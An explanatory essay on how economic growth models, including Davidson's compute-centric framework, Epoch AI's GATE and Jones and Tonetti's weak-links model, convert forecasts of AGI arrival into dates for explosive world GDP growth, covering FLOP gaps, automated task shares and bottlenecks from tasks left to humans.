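# How economic models connect forecasts of AGI with forecasts of explosive growth

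## What is being converted: AGI dates, growth thresholds and the years between them

Forecasts of the effects of advanced artificial intelligence use two kinds of date. One is the year by which AI will match people at most or all of their work. The other is the year in which world output will begin to grow several times faster than it does now. Economic models connect the two by deriving the effects on production, investment and growth from an assumption about what AI will be able to do. A few work in the opposite direction, from growth to AI capabilities. Modellers disagree about almost every step in this reasoning, and two who assume similar AI capabilities can reach dates for faster growth that are decades apart.

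### Dates for a capability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task a forecast covers as well as a human can, but forecasts differ considerably in which tasks they cover. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines AGI as the ability to perform all tasks that humans can perform, which seems to include physical work such as plumbing and surgery. A framework from the funder Open Philanthropy for estimating how fast AI will progress towards AGI includes only cognitive tasks, so it allows AGI to arrive without capable robots. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) also tie AGI to cognitive abilities, and they reserve the term "transformative AI" for unaided machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. They note that some writers already claim AGI is here, while its transformative economic effects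 have yet to come.

Growiec and Prettner also collect published arrival dates for transformative AI. The earliest is 2027, from two scenario forecasts. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2032 in April 2026. Later dates are 2040, from a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computation human-level AI needs, and 2047, from a survey of AI researchers.

The 2040 and 2047 dates are forecasts of different things. The surveyed researchers were dating AI that outperforms humans at all tasks. According to Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Cotra used "transformative AI" for AI that makes the world economy grow at roughly 20–30% a year. Because that definition already includes faster growth, a date based on it can't be used as a starting point for estimating how many years later growth will speed up. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP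 as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, quotes a version of Cotra's definition that assumes people use the AI wherever that would be profitable. A date under that version assumes no delay in adoption, so the real economy may reach that growth rate years later.

### Dates for a growth rate

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Explosive growth means GWP growth of 30% a year or more, about ten times the recent rate. An economy growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, at 3% in about 23 years, and at 30% in about 2.6 years. Over 25 years, 3% growth roughly doubles output, while 30% growth multiplies it by about 700. Davidson points out in his shorter companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), that the electrification of Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950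 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) tightens the definition by requiring GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that recoveries don't count. If a war cut world output by 30% and output then rose by 40%, the annual growth rate would look explosive even though the world was still slightly poorer than before the war.

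The 30% threshold continues a historical pattern of tenfold increases in growth and marks no special point in the models. According to Davidson, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A simple curve fitted to that history reaches infinite GWP by 2047. Nobody takes the infinity literally, but the extrapolation shows that a forecaster can date explosive growth from output data alone, with no view on when AGI arrives. Extrapolating steady growth is just as easy. Income per head in the leading economies has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, and most long-run economic projections extend that rate to 2100.

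### The implied gap

The implied gap is the number of years from AGI to the date when growth crosses a stated threshold. It is negative if growth crosses first. If a model puts AGI in 2035 and has growth passing 10% a year in 2033 and 30% in 2041, the implied gap is minus two years at the 10% threshold and plus six at the 30% threshold. If growth never reaches the threshold, the gap is undefined, and averaging only the futures that reach it would make the conversion look faster and more certain than it is.

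Most forecasters give probabilities rather than single dates, and those probabilities also depend on the gap between AGI and explosive growth. Davidson put at least 10% on AI driving explosive growth by 2100. That is roughly a better than 30% chance that human-level AI arrives in time for growth to ramp up, multiplied by a better than one-in-three chance that explosive growth follows if it does. The first probability depends on the length of the gap, since human-level AI in 2098 would probably be too late. Erdil and Besiroglu say the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are about even. Since this is the chance of both events, their chance of explosive growth given widespread automation must be at least about half. Without this kind of split, a reader cannot tell whether a low growth forecast comes from doubt about the technology or about the economics.

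### Why neither date gives the other

AI capabilities can exist for years before they affect output. Kokotajlo argues that they cause faster GWP growth and so come some time before it. He imagines a human-level system so large that an hour of its thinking costs $10,000. It would count as AGI but do little for the economy until the cost fell a long way. He also describes a world in which inventions take several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. These hypothetical scenarios show that the delay has to be estimated separately, but not how long it is.

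A second obstacle is the way GDP growth is measured. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, points out that real GDP growth (growth after removing the effect of inflation) is an average of the growth rates of individual goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. In his example, food output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by only 1% a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their money on quartets, and measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%, even though nobody eats less and people now have music too. Similarly, an economy of robots could produce a huge abundance of existing goods while GDP growth stayed modest, if the robots also kept inventing new goods whose output grew more slowly.

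Trammell regards growth far above 30% as the natural central case if machines come to do everything. But he also gives about a one-in-three chance that some good in fixed supply, such as natural resources or the human touch, permanently holds GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. Adding the chance of slow growth under full automation, he arrives at roughly even odds that growth peaks at no more than ten times today's rate, which would leave no meaningful date for crossing the 30% threshold. He makes clear that these odds are his own judgement, and I would not rely on the exact figures, but the spending-share effect behind them is ordinary national accounting.

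### The ideas the models share

Most growth models of AI treat the economy as a set of tasks. Korinek and Suh, for example, break human work into small tasks that differ in complexity, and technical progress lets machines take over increasingly complex ones. The automated share is the fraction of all tasks, weighted by value, that AI can perform. Some models instead count only the tasks AI does perform, which can be a much smaller share.

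How much output rises when AI automates a given share of tasks depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. Suppose a consultant spends half her week drafting reports and half visiting clients, and needs one report for every visit. If AI drafts the reports, she can move all her hours to visits and serve twice as many clients. She cannot more than double her output, however many reports AI can draft, and if she cannot shift her hours, she serves no more clients than before. If clients would accept extra reports in place of visits, the limit disappears.

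The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, spending shifts towards the scarce tasks as the automated ones get cheaper, and the scarce tasks limit output. Economists call this a bottleneck, or a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. When the elasticity is above 1, spending shifts towards the cheaper tasks and the scarce ones matter less and less.

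The consultant's doubling is a one-off gain, so its effect on growth depends on how fast it arrives. Growth would be 100% if the doubling took one year, but only about 3.5% a year if it took twenty. Erdil and Besiroglu count a burst of rapid automation as one of three routes to explosive growth, though that growth might be temporary.

Lasting acceleration needs a self-reinforcing process, and capital accumulation is the obvious candidate. Capital means equipment, buildings and machines, which an economy can accumulate by investing part of its output. Davidson gives the example of handing out laptops by the billion. The first billion raise productivity, but after ten billion the next billion barely matter, because there are too few people to use them. If AI systems could do any work a person can do on a laptop, the shortage of workers would go away, and investment could expand the workforce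 and its tools together.

The other feedback loop runs through research. In a semi-endogenous growth model, research raises productivity, but each 1% gain takes more research effort than the last. Davidson uses this to explain why the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years while income per head has grown at a constant rate. In such a model, steady growth requires an ever larger research workforce, which for humans ultimately means a growing population. AI researchers would loosen that constraint, because the economy could use its output to build more of them. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe the two loops by saying that AI in production lets capital "self-replicate" and AI in research lets it "self-improve".

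Some historical evidence supports the research loop, though it is not overwhelming. Davidson argues that for most of history more ideas meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people meant more ideas, so growth sped up. In his account, the loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier, and growth levelled off. The pre-modern data are very uncertain, and many economists explain the take-off by a one-time structural change around the industrial revolution, which gives less reason to expect AI to cause another take-off. Erdil and Besiroglu find the semi-endogenous account fairly persuasive but give some weight to theories that treat institutions as the main cause.

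### Five steps from one date to the other

A full conversion has five steps. First, the modeller estimates what share of the economy's tasks the AI available in each year can automate. That AI is often measured in effective compute, which is computing operations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use them. Second, the modeller works out how much output the automated tasks add, given any bottlenecks from the tasks humans still do. Third, part of that output is reinvested in chips, data centres, robots and factories, which adds machine workers and raises output again. Fourth, AI contributes to research that improves hardware, software and perhaps technology in general, subject to diminishing returns. Fifth, the modeller accounts for adoption, because firms must reorganise, buy equipment and often get permission before AI does the work it can do. The adoption lag is the time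 between AI being able to do a task at a profit and AI doing it across the economy.

Few models cover all five. *GATE* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is among the more complete. One module turns investment into effective compute. The next turns effective compute into automation by increasing both the number of kinds of task AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available for each. The last combines human work, AI work and capital into output, some of which goes back into AI. GATE's research feedback covers AI hardware and software but leaves out productivity growth from other research. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, acknowledge that the model does not explicitly include the spread of technology through the economy or the robotics that manual tasks require. They also specify that full automation in GATE means AI could perform every labour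 task, whether or not it does.

Potlogea and Ho report that GATE, with its default settings, can produce growth above 20% a year, enough to double output in under four years, with only 30% of tasks automated. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to suppose that AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist still expected growth of only about 3.5% a year by 2050, which doubles output in about 20 years. If explosive growth means 20% a year, GATE implies that it starts before AGI, while the median economist's forecast implies that it starts more than two decades after AGI, if at all.

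The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the survey concerns the United States and GATE the world, and Potlogea and Ho call their results qualitative. But the cost of running AI is unlikely to explain the gap, because the survey counted a capability as achieved only if AI could match humans on price and reliability. Respondents were also told that regulation, social norms and integration problems could delay deployment.

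## Turning an AGI date into a path of automated tasks

An AGI date marks when the share of tasks AI can perform reaches 100%. Compute-based models describe the path to that point by ranking tasks from easy to hard and assuming that growth in computing power lets AI perform progressively harder ones. The models differ in what share of tasks machines already perform, how much harder the hard tasks are than the easy ones, and whether the list of tasks has an end.

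### Entering the date directly

The simplest approach uses the AGI date as a direct input to the model. Korinek and Suh define an automation index, which is the complexity of the most complex task that machines can do, and assume that it grows exponentially, as computing power has. They measure a task's complexity by the computation a machine needs to do it, which can differ greatly from how hard people find it. Adding two numbers takes a computer a single operation, while walking over uneven ground takes a great many, even though most people do it without thinking.

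The automated share at any date is the proportion of tasks whose complexity is below the index. It therefore depends on how many tasks there are at each level of complexity and whether complexity has an upper limit. In their two AGI scenarios, Korinek and Suh assume a limit because the human brain has finite computing capacity, so nothing people do can require unlimited computation. The index reaches that limit after 20 years in the baseline scenario and 5 years in the aggressive one, the two ends of the range that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave for AGI in May 2023.

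With these settings, the automated share of tasks rises linearly, because each tenfold increase in the index adds the same fraction of all tasks and exponential growth produces tenfold increases at regular intervals. Both scenarios start with machines able to do 60.8% of tasks, so the share rises by about 2 percentage points a year if the remaining 39.2% is automated over 20 years, or by nearly 8 points a year if it is automated over 5.

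The business-as-usual scenario sets no upper limit on task complexity. Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, which leaves people with about 32% of all tasks after 20 years and 14% after a century. The automated share never reaches 100%, so there is no AGI date to convert. A fourth scenario mixes the two patterns. Machines take over a large block of tasks within a few years, then automate the long tail slowly, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons.

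In the AGI scenarios, a single number sets both the date of AGI and the length of the transition. If AGI is 20 years away, automation has to proceed steadily for 20 years. A forecaster who expects little automation until the late 2030s and rapid automation after that needs another parameter.

### The FLOP gap

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, and that better algorithms reduce the amount needed. His central estimate for AGI with 2020 algorithms is 10³⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, would need about 10³². The FLOP gap is the ratio between these two requirements, here a factor of 10,000, or four powers of ten. He thinks anything from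 one to eight powers of ten is plausible.

He admits the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes such as automated driving could account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy.

The evidence for the size of the gap is thin and conflicting. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had a training run about 300 times larger than its predecessor's, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might carry AI across the gap, which would make it about five powers of ten. He thinks the gap would be larger if AI can learn the easier tasks from examples that take seconds but needs examples lasting months for the rest. Comparing brain sizes suggests a much smaller gap, of only one or two powers of ten. A brain 10% larger goes with roughly 5 extra IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would add about 120, on what he calls a heroic extrapolation.

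The brain comparison looks like the weakest of these. As Davidson himself points out, people with high and low IQ scores are good at roughly the same kinds of thing, whereas AI can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another, so quite limited AI might still automate a lot of work. The GPT-3 comparison at least concerns AI, though it depends on one person's impression of how much better the model had become.

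The time needed to cross the gap depends on how fast effective compute grows. Developers can increase effective compute with better algorithms, cheaper chips or more spending on the largest training run. Davidson estimated that human investment alone would raise it by about half a power of ten a year on average, so a gap of four powers of ten would take about eight years to cross. A fuller simulation gave about twelve years, or five when it included AI helping to improve chips and algorithms.

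The AGI date and the length of the crossing are also linked. When Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with varying parameters, the median year for AI able to automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, and the median crossing from 20% took 2.9 years. When he lowered the median compute requirement for AGI to about 10³¹, the medians fell to 2034 and 1.7 years. A lower requirement leaves a smaller range of compute between today's systems and AGI, and developers can cover much of that range quickly by giving one training run a larger share of the world's chips. So a forecaster who brings AGI forward by ten years should usually shorten the crossing too.

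### GATE's automation function

*GATE* turns the gap into an explicit formula with three parameters. They are the initial automated share (f₀), the effective compute needed to automate everything (T), and the FLOP gap in powers of ten (Δ). If C is the effective compute behind the most capable AI, and logarithms are to base 10, the automated share f is:

- f = f₀, as long as log C is no higher than log T − Δ
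- f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log T + Δ) ÷ Δ, while log C is between log T − Δ and log T
- f = 1, once C exceeds T

The share of automated tasks stays flat until compute is within Δ orders of magnitude of the amount needed to automate every task, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. This rise has the same shape as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, except that the modeller can choose when it begins.

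The default for T is about 3 × 10³⁶ operations, which comes from Cotra's estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI. Users can choose any value from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The default initial automated share is 10%, with a range of 5% to 20%. In the model, a 10% share reproduces the rise in computing's share of world output from nothing to about 0.1% by the 2000s. It also matches the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that automation changed about 10% of the task content of production between 1987 and 2017.

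The default gap is 0.55 of the distance between T and the largest training run at the start of 2025, about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That distance is nearly 11 powers of ten, so the gap is about six. The choice is based on forecasts that AI will be capable of substantial automation within about a decade. A decade of growth at recent rates would add five powers of ten of compute, which puts the start of the climb in automation near 3 × 10³⁰. The argument is partly circular, because a forecast of when automation will take off helps to set the parameter that determines when it does so in the model. The modellers call the evidence weak and allow fractions from 0.4 to 0.8, or roughly four to nine powers of ten.

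The two gaps are not directly comparable because they have different starting points. Davidson's gap of four powers of ten runs from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks. The gap in *GATE* is six powers of ten and runs from 10% to 100% of all tasks, with about 5.3 of the six falling between 20% and 100%.

The shape of the curve below the starting point also matters. In the code of Davidson's model, every threshold, including those below 20%, depends on the gap between the 20% threshold and the AGI requirement. Suppose a forecaster decides that the last tasks are harder than she thought, so she raises the AGI requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ and keeps the 20% threshold at 10³². The compute needed for the first 5% of tasks then falls from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹, although she has learned nothing about easy tasks. GATE's formula avoids this, but it assumes that no further automation happens before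 the curve begins to climb.

### One AGI date, two early paths

Suppose AGI arrives in January 2032, the initial automated share f₀ is 10%, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Let Δ be the gap in effective compute between the initial share and full automation, measured in powers of ten. Each year covers one power of ten, so the number of years between any automated share f and AGI is Δ × (1 − f) ÷ (1 − f₀). For a share of 30%, the fraction is 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. AI therefore reaches 30% of tasks 3.1 years before AGI if the gap is four powers of ten, and 6.2 years before if it is eight.

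| Share of tasks AI can perform | Gap of 4 powers of ten | Gap of 8 powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (climb begins) | January 2028 | January 2024 |
| 30% | November 2028 | October 2025 |
| 50% | October 2029 | July 2027 |
| 75% | November 2030 | October 2029 |
| 100% | January 2032 | January 2032 |

Two forecasters who agree that AGI will arrive in 2032 can therefore disagree widely about what AI can do now. In October 2026, AI can do 10% of tasks under the narrow gap and about 41% under the wide gap. If some of the automation before AGI raises output, the two forecasters will also disagree about when growth should pick up.

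Slower growth in compute stretches the path further. At half a power of ten a year, Davidson's average for human investment alone, every interval in the table doubles. With the gap of eight, AI would have been able to do 30% of the world's work by the middle of 2019, which is not believable. An AGI date of 2032 therefore rules out some combinations of gap and compute growth. Davidson applied the same check when he discarded simulations in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which lowered his median gap from 4 powers of ten to 3.3.

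The date also constrains T. If training compute grows tenfold a year from 5 × 10²⁵ operations in January 2025, it reaches 5 × 10³² in January 2032. For full automation at that point, the compute requirement must be thousands of times lower than the default in *GATE* and slightly below the bottom of its range. A 2032 date therefore contradicts the other defaults, unless compute grows faster than tenfold a year or AI can make up for a smaller training run in some other way.

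### Can perform, could readily automate, has automated

One such way is to spend more computation when the AI runs. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. By default, *GATE* lets 100 times more running compute replace 10 times more training compute, up to a limit of 100,000 times more running compute. At that limit, AI can do a task with about 1/300 of the training compute it normally requires, but at 100,000 times the usual running cost. In the 2032 example, a factor of 300 in training compute corresponds to two and a half years. If AI that can do every task cheaply arrives in January 2032, AI that can do every task at enormous expense arrives in mid-2029, and a forecaster could reasonably call either one AGI.

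Davidson accounts for cost in his definition of "readily". AI can readily perform a task if firms would profit from the engineering and reorganisation needed to use it, and could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority. AI could readily *automate* the task if there is also enough computing power for it to replace everyone who now does it. The requirement that AI fit into workplaces within a year tends to narrow the FLOP gap, because if firms find it hard to hand over only part of a job, AI that can readily do 20% of tasks has to be nearly as capable as AI that can do them all.

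The number of AI copies that can be run matters less than one might expect. In *GATE*, the compute needed to replace one worker for a year ranges from 10¹⁵ operations for the easiest tasks to 10²⁴ for the hardest. The compute available for running AI at the start of 2025, about 10²⁸ operations a year, could have replaced only 10,000 workers on the hardest tasks. If it grew tenfold a year, it could replace 100 billion by January 2032. In Davidson's simulations, too, a shortage of compute for running AI rarely holds automation back.

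AI may have automated fewer tasks than it could. Korinek and Suh use a second distribution for the tasks society chooses to automate, whose share can never exceed the technically feasible share. They give the examples of priests, judges and lawmakers, whose work people may want to reserve for humans long after machines can do it. The chosen share might follow the feasible share after a delay, or it might stay below 100% permanently. Davidson's model has no delay between developing AI and deploying it, so its path shows what AI could do a year after firms decided to deploy it, whether or not they ever do.

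These distinctions help explain why the starting shares differ so much. In 2023 Davidson put the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate below 1%, because the market for AI was worth at most $100 billion a year and he estimated that automating 1% would add about $500 billion. The 10% in *GATE* comes mostly from computing and automation that predate modern AI. The 60.8% in Korinek and Suh's model covers tasks done by any kind of capital, and they chose it so that workers would receive 66% of income.

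All three numbers are estimates of what machines can do, based on what people already use them for. If machines can do more than that, the numbers are too low, and spending data can't show by how much. Some writers claim that AGI is already here. They may be wrong, or there may be a large gap between what machines can do and how people use them.

The wide-gap path can be used to judge how large that lead would have to be. Davidson values the ability to automate 20% of cognitive work at about $10 trillion a year, since roughly half of a $100 trillion world economy goes to labour. On the same arithmetic, the 41% that the gap of eight implies for October 2026 would be worth about $20 trillion a year. If "can" meant "could readily automate", firms would be passing up most of that sum even though they could claim it after a year of reorganisation. The wide gap is therefore easier to reconcile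 with a 2032 date if "can" also covers AI that is too expensive, or too awkward to fit into existing work, to be worth using.

### Cognitive and physical tasks

An AGI date for cognitive tasks leaves out some of the economy, though less than the word "cognitive" suggests. Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. This definition excludes only the physical action itself, so a plumber's work is partly cognitive because it includes making sense of what he sees.

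*GATE* does not separate cognitive tasks from physical ones, so full automation in it includes physical work such as fitting a pipe. It omits the distinction because there are no good measurements of the value of physical tasks or of what robots need to do them. Its compute requirement nevertheless comes from estimates for AI systems alone. Korinek and Suh focus on cognitive tasks in their baseline model but argue that computation limits physical automation too, as the example of walking suggests. Their argument is reasonable for controlling robots, but it does not account for the need to manufacture them.

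Suppose cognitive tasks make up 70% of the value of all work. If AI masters every cognitive task in January 2032, at most 70% of work by value is automated on that date, and the timing for the other 30% depends on progress in robotics. A modeller who enters January 2032 as the date of full automation therefore assumes that the other 30% is automated by then. In a model where scarce tasks hold back output, this can be the most important assumption.

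### Whether compute decides what AI can do

Epoch AI warns that GATE's outputs are conditional forecasts, which assume that AI improves solely through more computation and better algorithms. A modeller can account for uneven abilities, such as AI being better at arithmetic than at walking, by ranking tasks by how hard they are for AI. But the ranking can change, which is a problem for GATE's assumption. Some algorithmic advances let AI do the same tasks with less compute, while others let it do new tasks, and GATE adds both to the same stock of effective compute. If developers put most of their effort into programming, programming tasks will become easier to automate at a given level of compute, while other tasks will stay as hard as before.

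Neither Davidson's model nor GATE includes data as an input. *GATE* warns that public training data may run out, and that tasks requiring physical experiments will be especially expensive to learn. Davidson thinks including data could make the crossing slower or faster, depending on how quickly people can produce it. If the AGI date is held fixed, a shortage of data for the hardest tasks works like a wider gap. The last tasks take longer, so AI must have mastered the easier ones earlier.

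The time needed to move data between chips may also limit the size of training runs. *GATE* cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), who found that this delay could severely restrict training beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Even at the top of that range, better algorithms would have to make training more than 100,000 times as efficient to reach the default requirement for full automation. The path of automation would then depend mainly on algorithmic progress, which is harder to measure than chip production.

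All three models use a fixed list of tasks, and new kinds of work complicate this. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old elementary tasks. Someone writing instructions for an AI system, for instance, decides what they want, drafts a request, judges the answer and chooses whether to try again, all of which people did long before such systems existed. This is a good reason to think AI that can do every elementary task could also do jobs nobody has invented yet. The argument is less helpful before AI reaches that point, because new jobs may consist largely of the tasks AI still can't do. Davidson weights tasks by their value in 2020, so AI that can do 20% of them might cover a much smaller part of the economy of 2030.

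Early progress may reveal little about whether the path will be completed. An optional setting in *GATE* gives investors several possible automation curves that coincide at first, with all but one levelling off before 100%. Investors can rule out a curve that stops at 60% only when AI passes 60%, and until then the risk of a plateau can make them invest less. The true curve always reaches 100%, because the model is meant for studying the transition to AGI. A forecaster who starts from an AGI date also assumes that automation reaches 100%. If the long tail in Korinek and Suh's mixed scenario is the better description, AGI would never arrive, even though the early data could look the same.

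## How much output a given share of automated tasks produces

To forecast output from the share of tasks AI can do each year, a forecaster also needs a production function, a formula that turns amounts of work into amounts of goods and services. Most of the models use the same kind, built around the elasticity of substitution. When that elasticity is below 1, the tasks left to people limit output, and the formula gives the limit.

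### The ceiling on output

*GATE* combines all the work in the economy, by people and by AI, into one quantity called the labour composite. If qᵢ is the amount of task i that people and AI complete, the composite Q is:

- Q = (∫ qᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), where the integral runs over all tasks

The parameter ρ (rho) expresses the elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) in another form, ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ, so an elasticity below 1 makes ρ negative. GATE's default ρ is −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61.

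Suppose every task starts with one unit of labour, so that Q equals 1, and AI then makes a fraction f of the tasks free and unlimited. An infinite quantity raised to a negative power is zero, so the automated tasks drop out of the sum and only the remaining 1 − f count. If the displaced workers cannot do anything else, each remaining task still gets one unit of labour:

- Q = (1 − f)^(1/ρ)

If the displaced workers spread out over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1 ÷ (1 − f) units, and the ceiling is higher:

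- Q = (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

World output rises by less than Q because it also depends on capital. GATE raises the labour composite to the power 0.65 by default, so doubling the composite with the same capital increases output by about 57%. The table gives the ceilings for ρ = −0.65 as multiples of the starting level.

| Share of tasks that become free | Labour composite, workers move | Labour composite, workers cannot move | World output, workers move | World output, workers cannot move |
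|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 346 | 35 | 45 | 10 |

The consultant who needed one report for every client visit is the limiting case, with an elasticity of zero. As ρ goes to minus infinity, the two formulas match her example, in which output doubles if she can move her hours and does not change if she cannot.

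By default, workers in GATE move between tasks without friction. The alternative setting gives each worker the skills for only one task, which GATE's designers call extremely conservative. Reality must lie somewhere between the two. With 90% of tasks automated, output could rise 45-fold if all displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, but only tenfold if none did.

No task is completely free, but the economy can get close to the ceiling with a finite amount of AI. If AI takes over half of all tasks and supplies ten times the original quantity of each, the labour composite rises by a factor of 3.7, against a ceiling of 5.8. At a hundred times the original quantity, the factor is 5.2. Beyond that, more AI workers on the same tasks add little, and larger gains require automating more tasks.

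### From levels to growth

These figures are levels, so, as with the consultant's doubling, their effect on growth depends on how fast the gains arrive. If workers are free to move, raising the automated share from 50% to 70% lifts the output ceiling by about 130%. That is 52% a year if the increase takes two years, but 4.3% a year if it takes twenty.

Let x be the automation rate, the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If workers can move between tasks, the ceiling on the labour composite grows at x ÷ (1 − σ) a year, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Each 1% cut in the tasks left to people raises the ceiling by about 2.5% with GATE's elasticity, and by about 1.4% with an elasticity of 0.3.

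This rule is behind the influential finding in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) that growth can stay constant if a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year. If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year, the human share halves about every 35 years. Each halving multiplies the output that the remaining labour can support by the same factor, so growth stays steady as the human share falls to a quarter, then an eighth. Automation could therefore continue for 150 years without visibly changing the growth rate.

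Automation has an opposing effect on capital in this model, because it spreads the same machines over more tasks. Investment can make up for this by adding machines, but it can't increase the number of people.

If machines take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, such as 2%, some tasks always remain, so a constant automation rate is incompatible with reaching AGI on a particular date. For no tasks to remain by that date, the rate has to rise without limit. When the automated share of all tasks rises in a straight line, as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, the rate is one divided by the number of years left until full automation. It is 5% twenty years before full automation, 10% ten years before and 50% two years before. Their business-as-usual scenario has a constant rate.

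Anyone who enters an AGI date into this production function is therefore assuming that automation will become much faster than it has ever been. Aghion, Jones and Jones accepted that growth could explode if AI took over all the work of producing both goods and ideas. Their argument for steady growth applies to an economy in which some of that work is never automated.

### What past automation suggests

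Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure the automation rate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". In their model, a machine or a person can do any given task, and firms switch to the machine as soon as it becomes cheaper. Switching doesn't raise productivity at first, because the two cost the same at that point. Productivity rises afterwards because machines keep improving, while people improve slowly if at all.

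Measuring this requires a history of which tasks machines did and when. Jones and Tonetti had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in the American private business sector and judge which of them machines performed in each decade. By this estimate, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. These shares include work automated generations ago, so they are not comparable with GATE's starting share of 10%.

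Jones and Tonetti then compared this with growth in labour productivity, which rose by 2.3% a year between 1950 and 2023 after adjusting for changes in labour's share of income. With an elasticity of 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% accounts for about 2.4 percentage points (1.7 ÷ 0.7), leaving roughly −0.1 points for everything else, including any improvement in how well people do individual tasks. They conclude that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and that freezing the set of automated tasks in 1950 would have eliminated 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that extra workers and capital do not explain).

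The estimate is only as reliable as the language model's history of automation, which the paper calls a "heroic measurement". If the true automation rate were half as high, the gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the result would disappear. The estimate also assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs, and that the elasticity is 0.3. At an elasticity of 0.1, freezing automation would have reduced productivity growth by 57%. At 0.5, it would have reduced growth by 134%, meaning that productivity would have fallen.

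### When growth accelerates in the simulations

Jones and Tonetti then ran the model forward, with part of output going to research that improves machines. The same bottlenecks slow research, which slows the feedback between automation and new ideas.

In a simulation where automation continues as it has in the private business sector, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. Jones and Tonetti tried three versions of the distant future: machines eventually do everything, 3% of tasks stay human permanently, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so growth data from the coming decades would be almost no help in determining which is right.

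In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, which they regard as an extreme scenario, machines across the whole economy improve as quickly as they have in computer manufacturing. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth therefore reaches the 30% threshold between 2040 and 2060.

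These estimates are still changing. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti put output 19% above trend by 2060 in the slow case, and the March 2026 version puts it 13% above. The fast case has become faster. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a set of slides from about a month later, shows growth reaching 13%, and *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post critical of the model, gives 2040 as the date. None of these revisions changes the basic finding that the acceleration is slow. In the abstract of a paper with the same title as the slides, Jones explains that growth speeds up only once the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

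The critics mostly dispute the automation path. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match people at physical work by about 2030, and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. The model supports the second claim, because when machines do everything, output depends on capital alone, and investment can expand capital. The disagreement is therefore about whether robots will be ready by 2030, which a production function cannot settle. The post's evidence for that date is mostly progress on AI benchmarks, which the blogger extends to physical tasks with little direct support.

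Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects instead to the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task together, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where improvements are most profitable. I find this only partly convincing, because companies have had the same incentive since 1950 and the measured automation rate already reflects it. Coey's other objection seems stronger. The model assumes each task is done either by a machine or by a person, so better machines never make people faster at the work they still do. But a nurse who spends less time finding the right record can see more patients, even if nobody has automated nursing. If AI helps with enough of the remaining tasks, the ceiling on output rises without any increase in the automated share.

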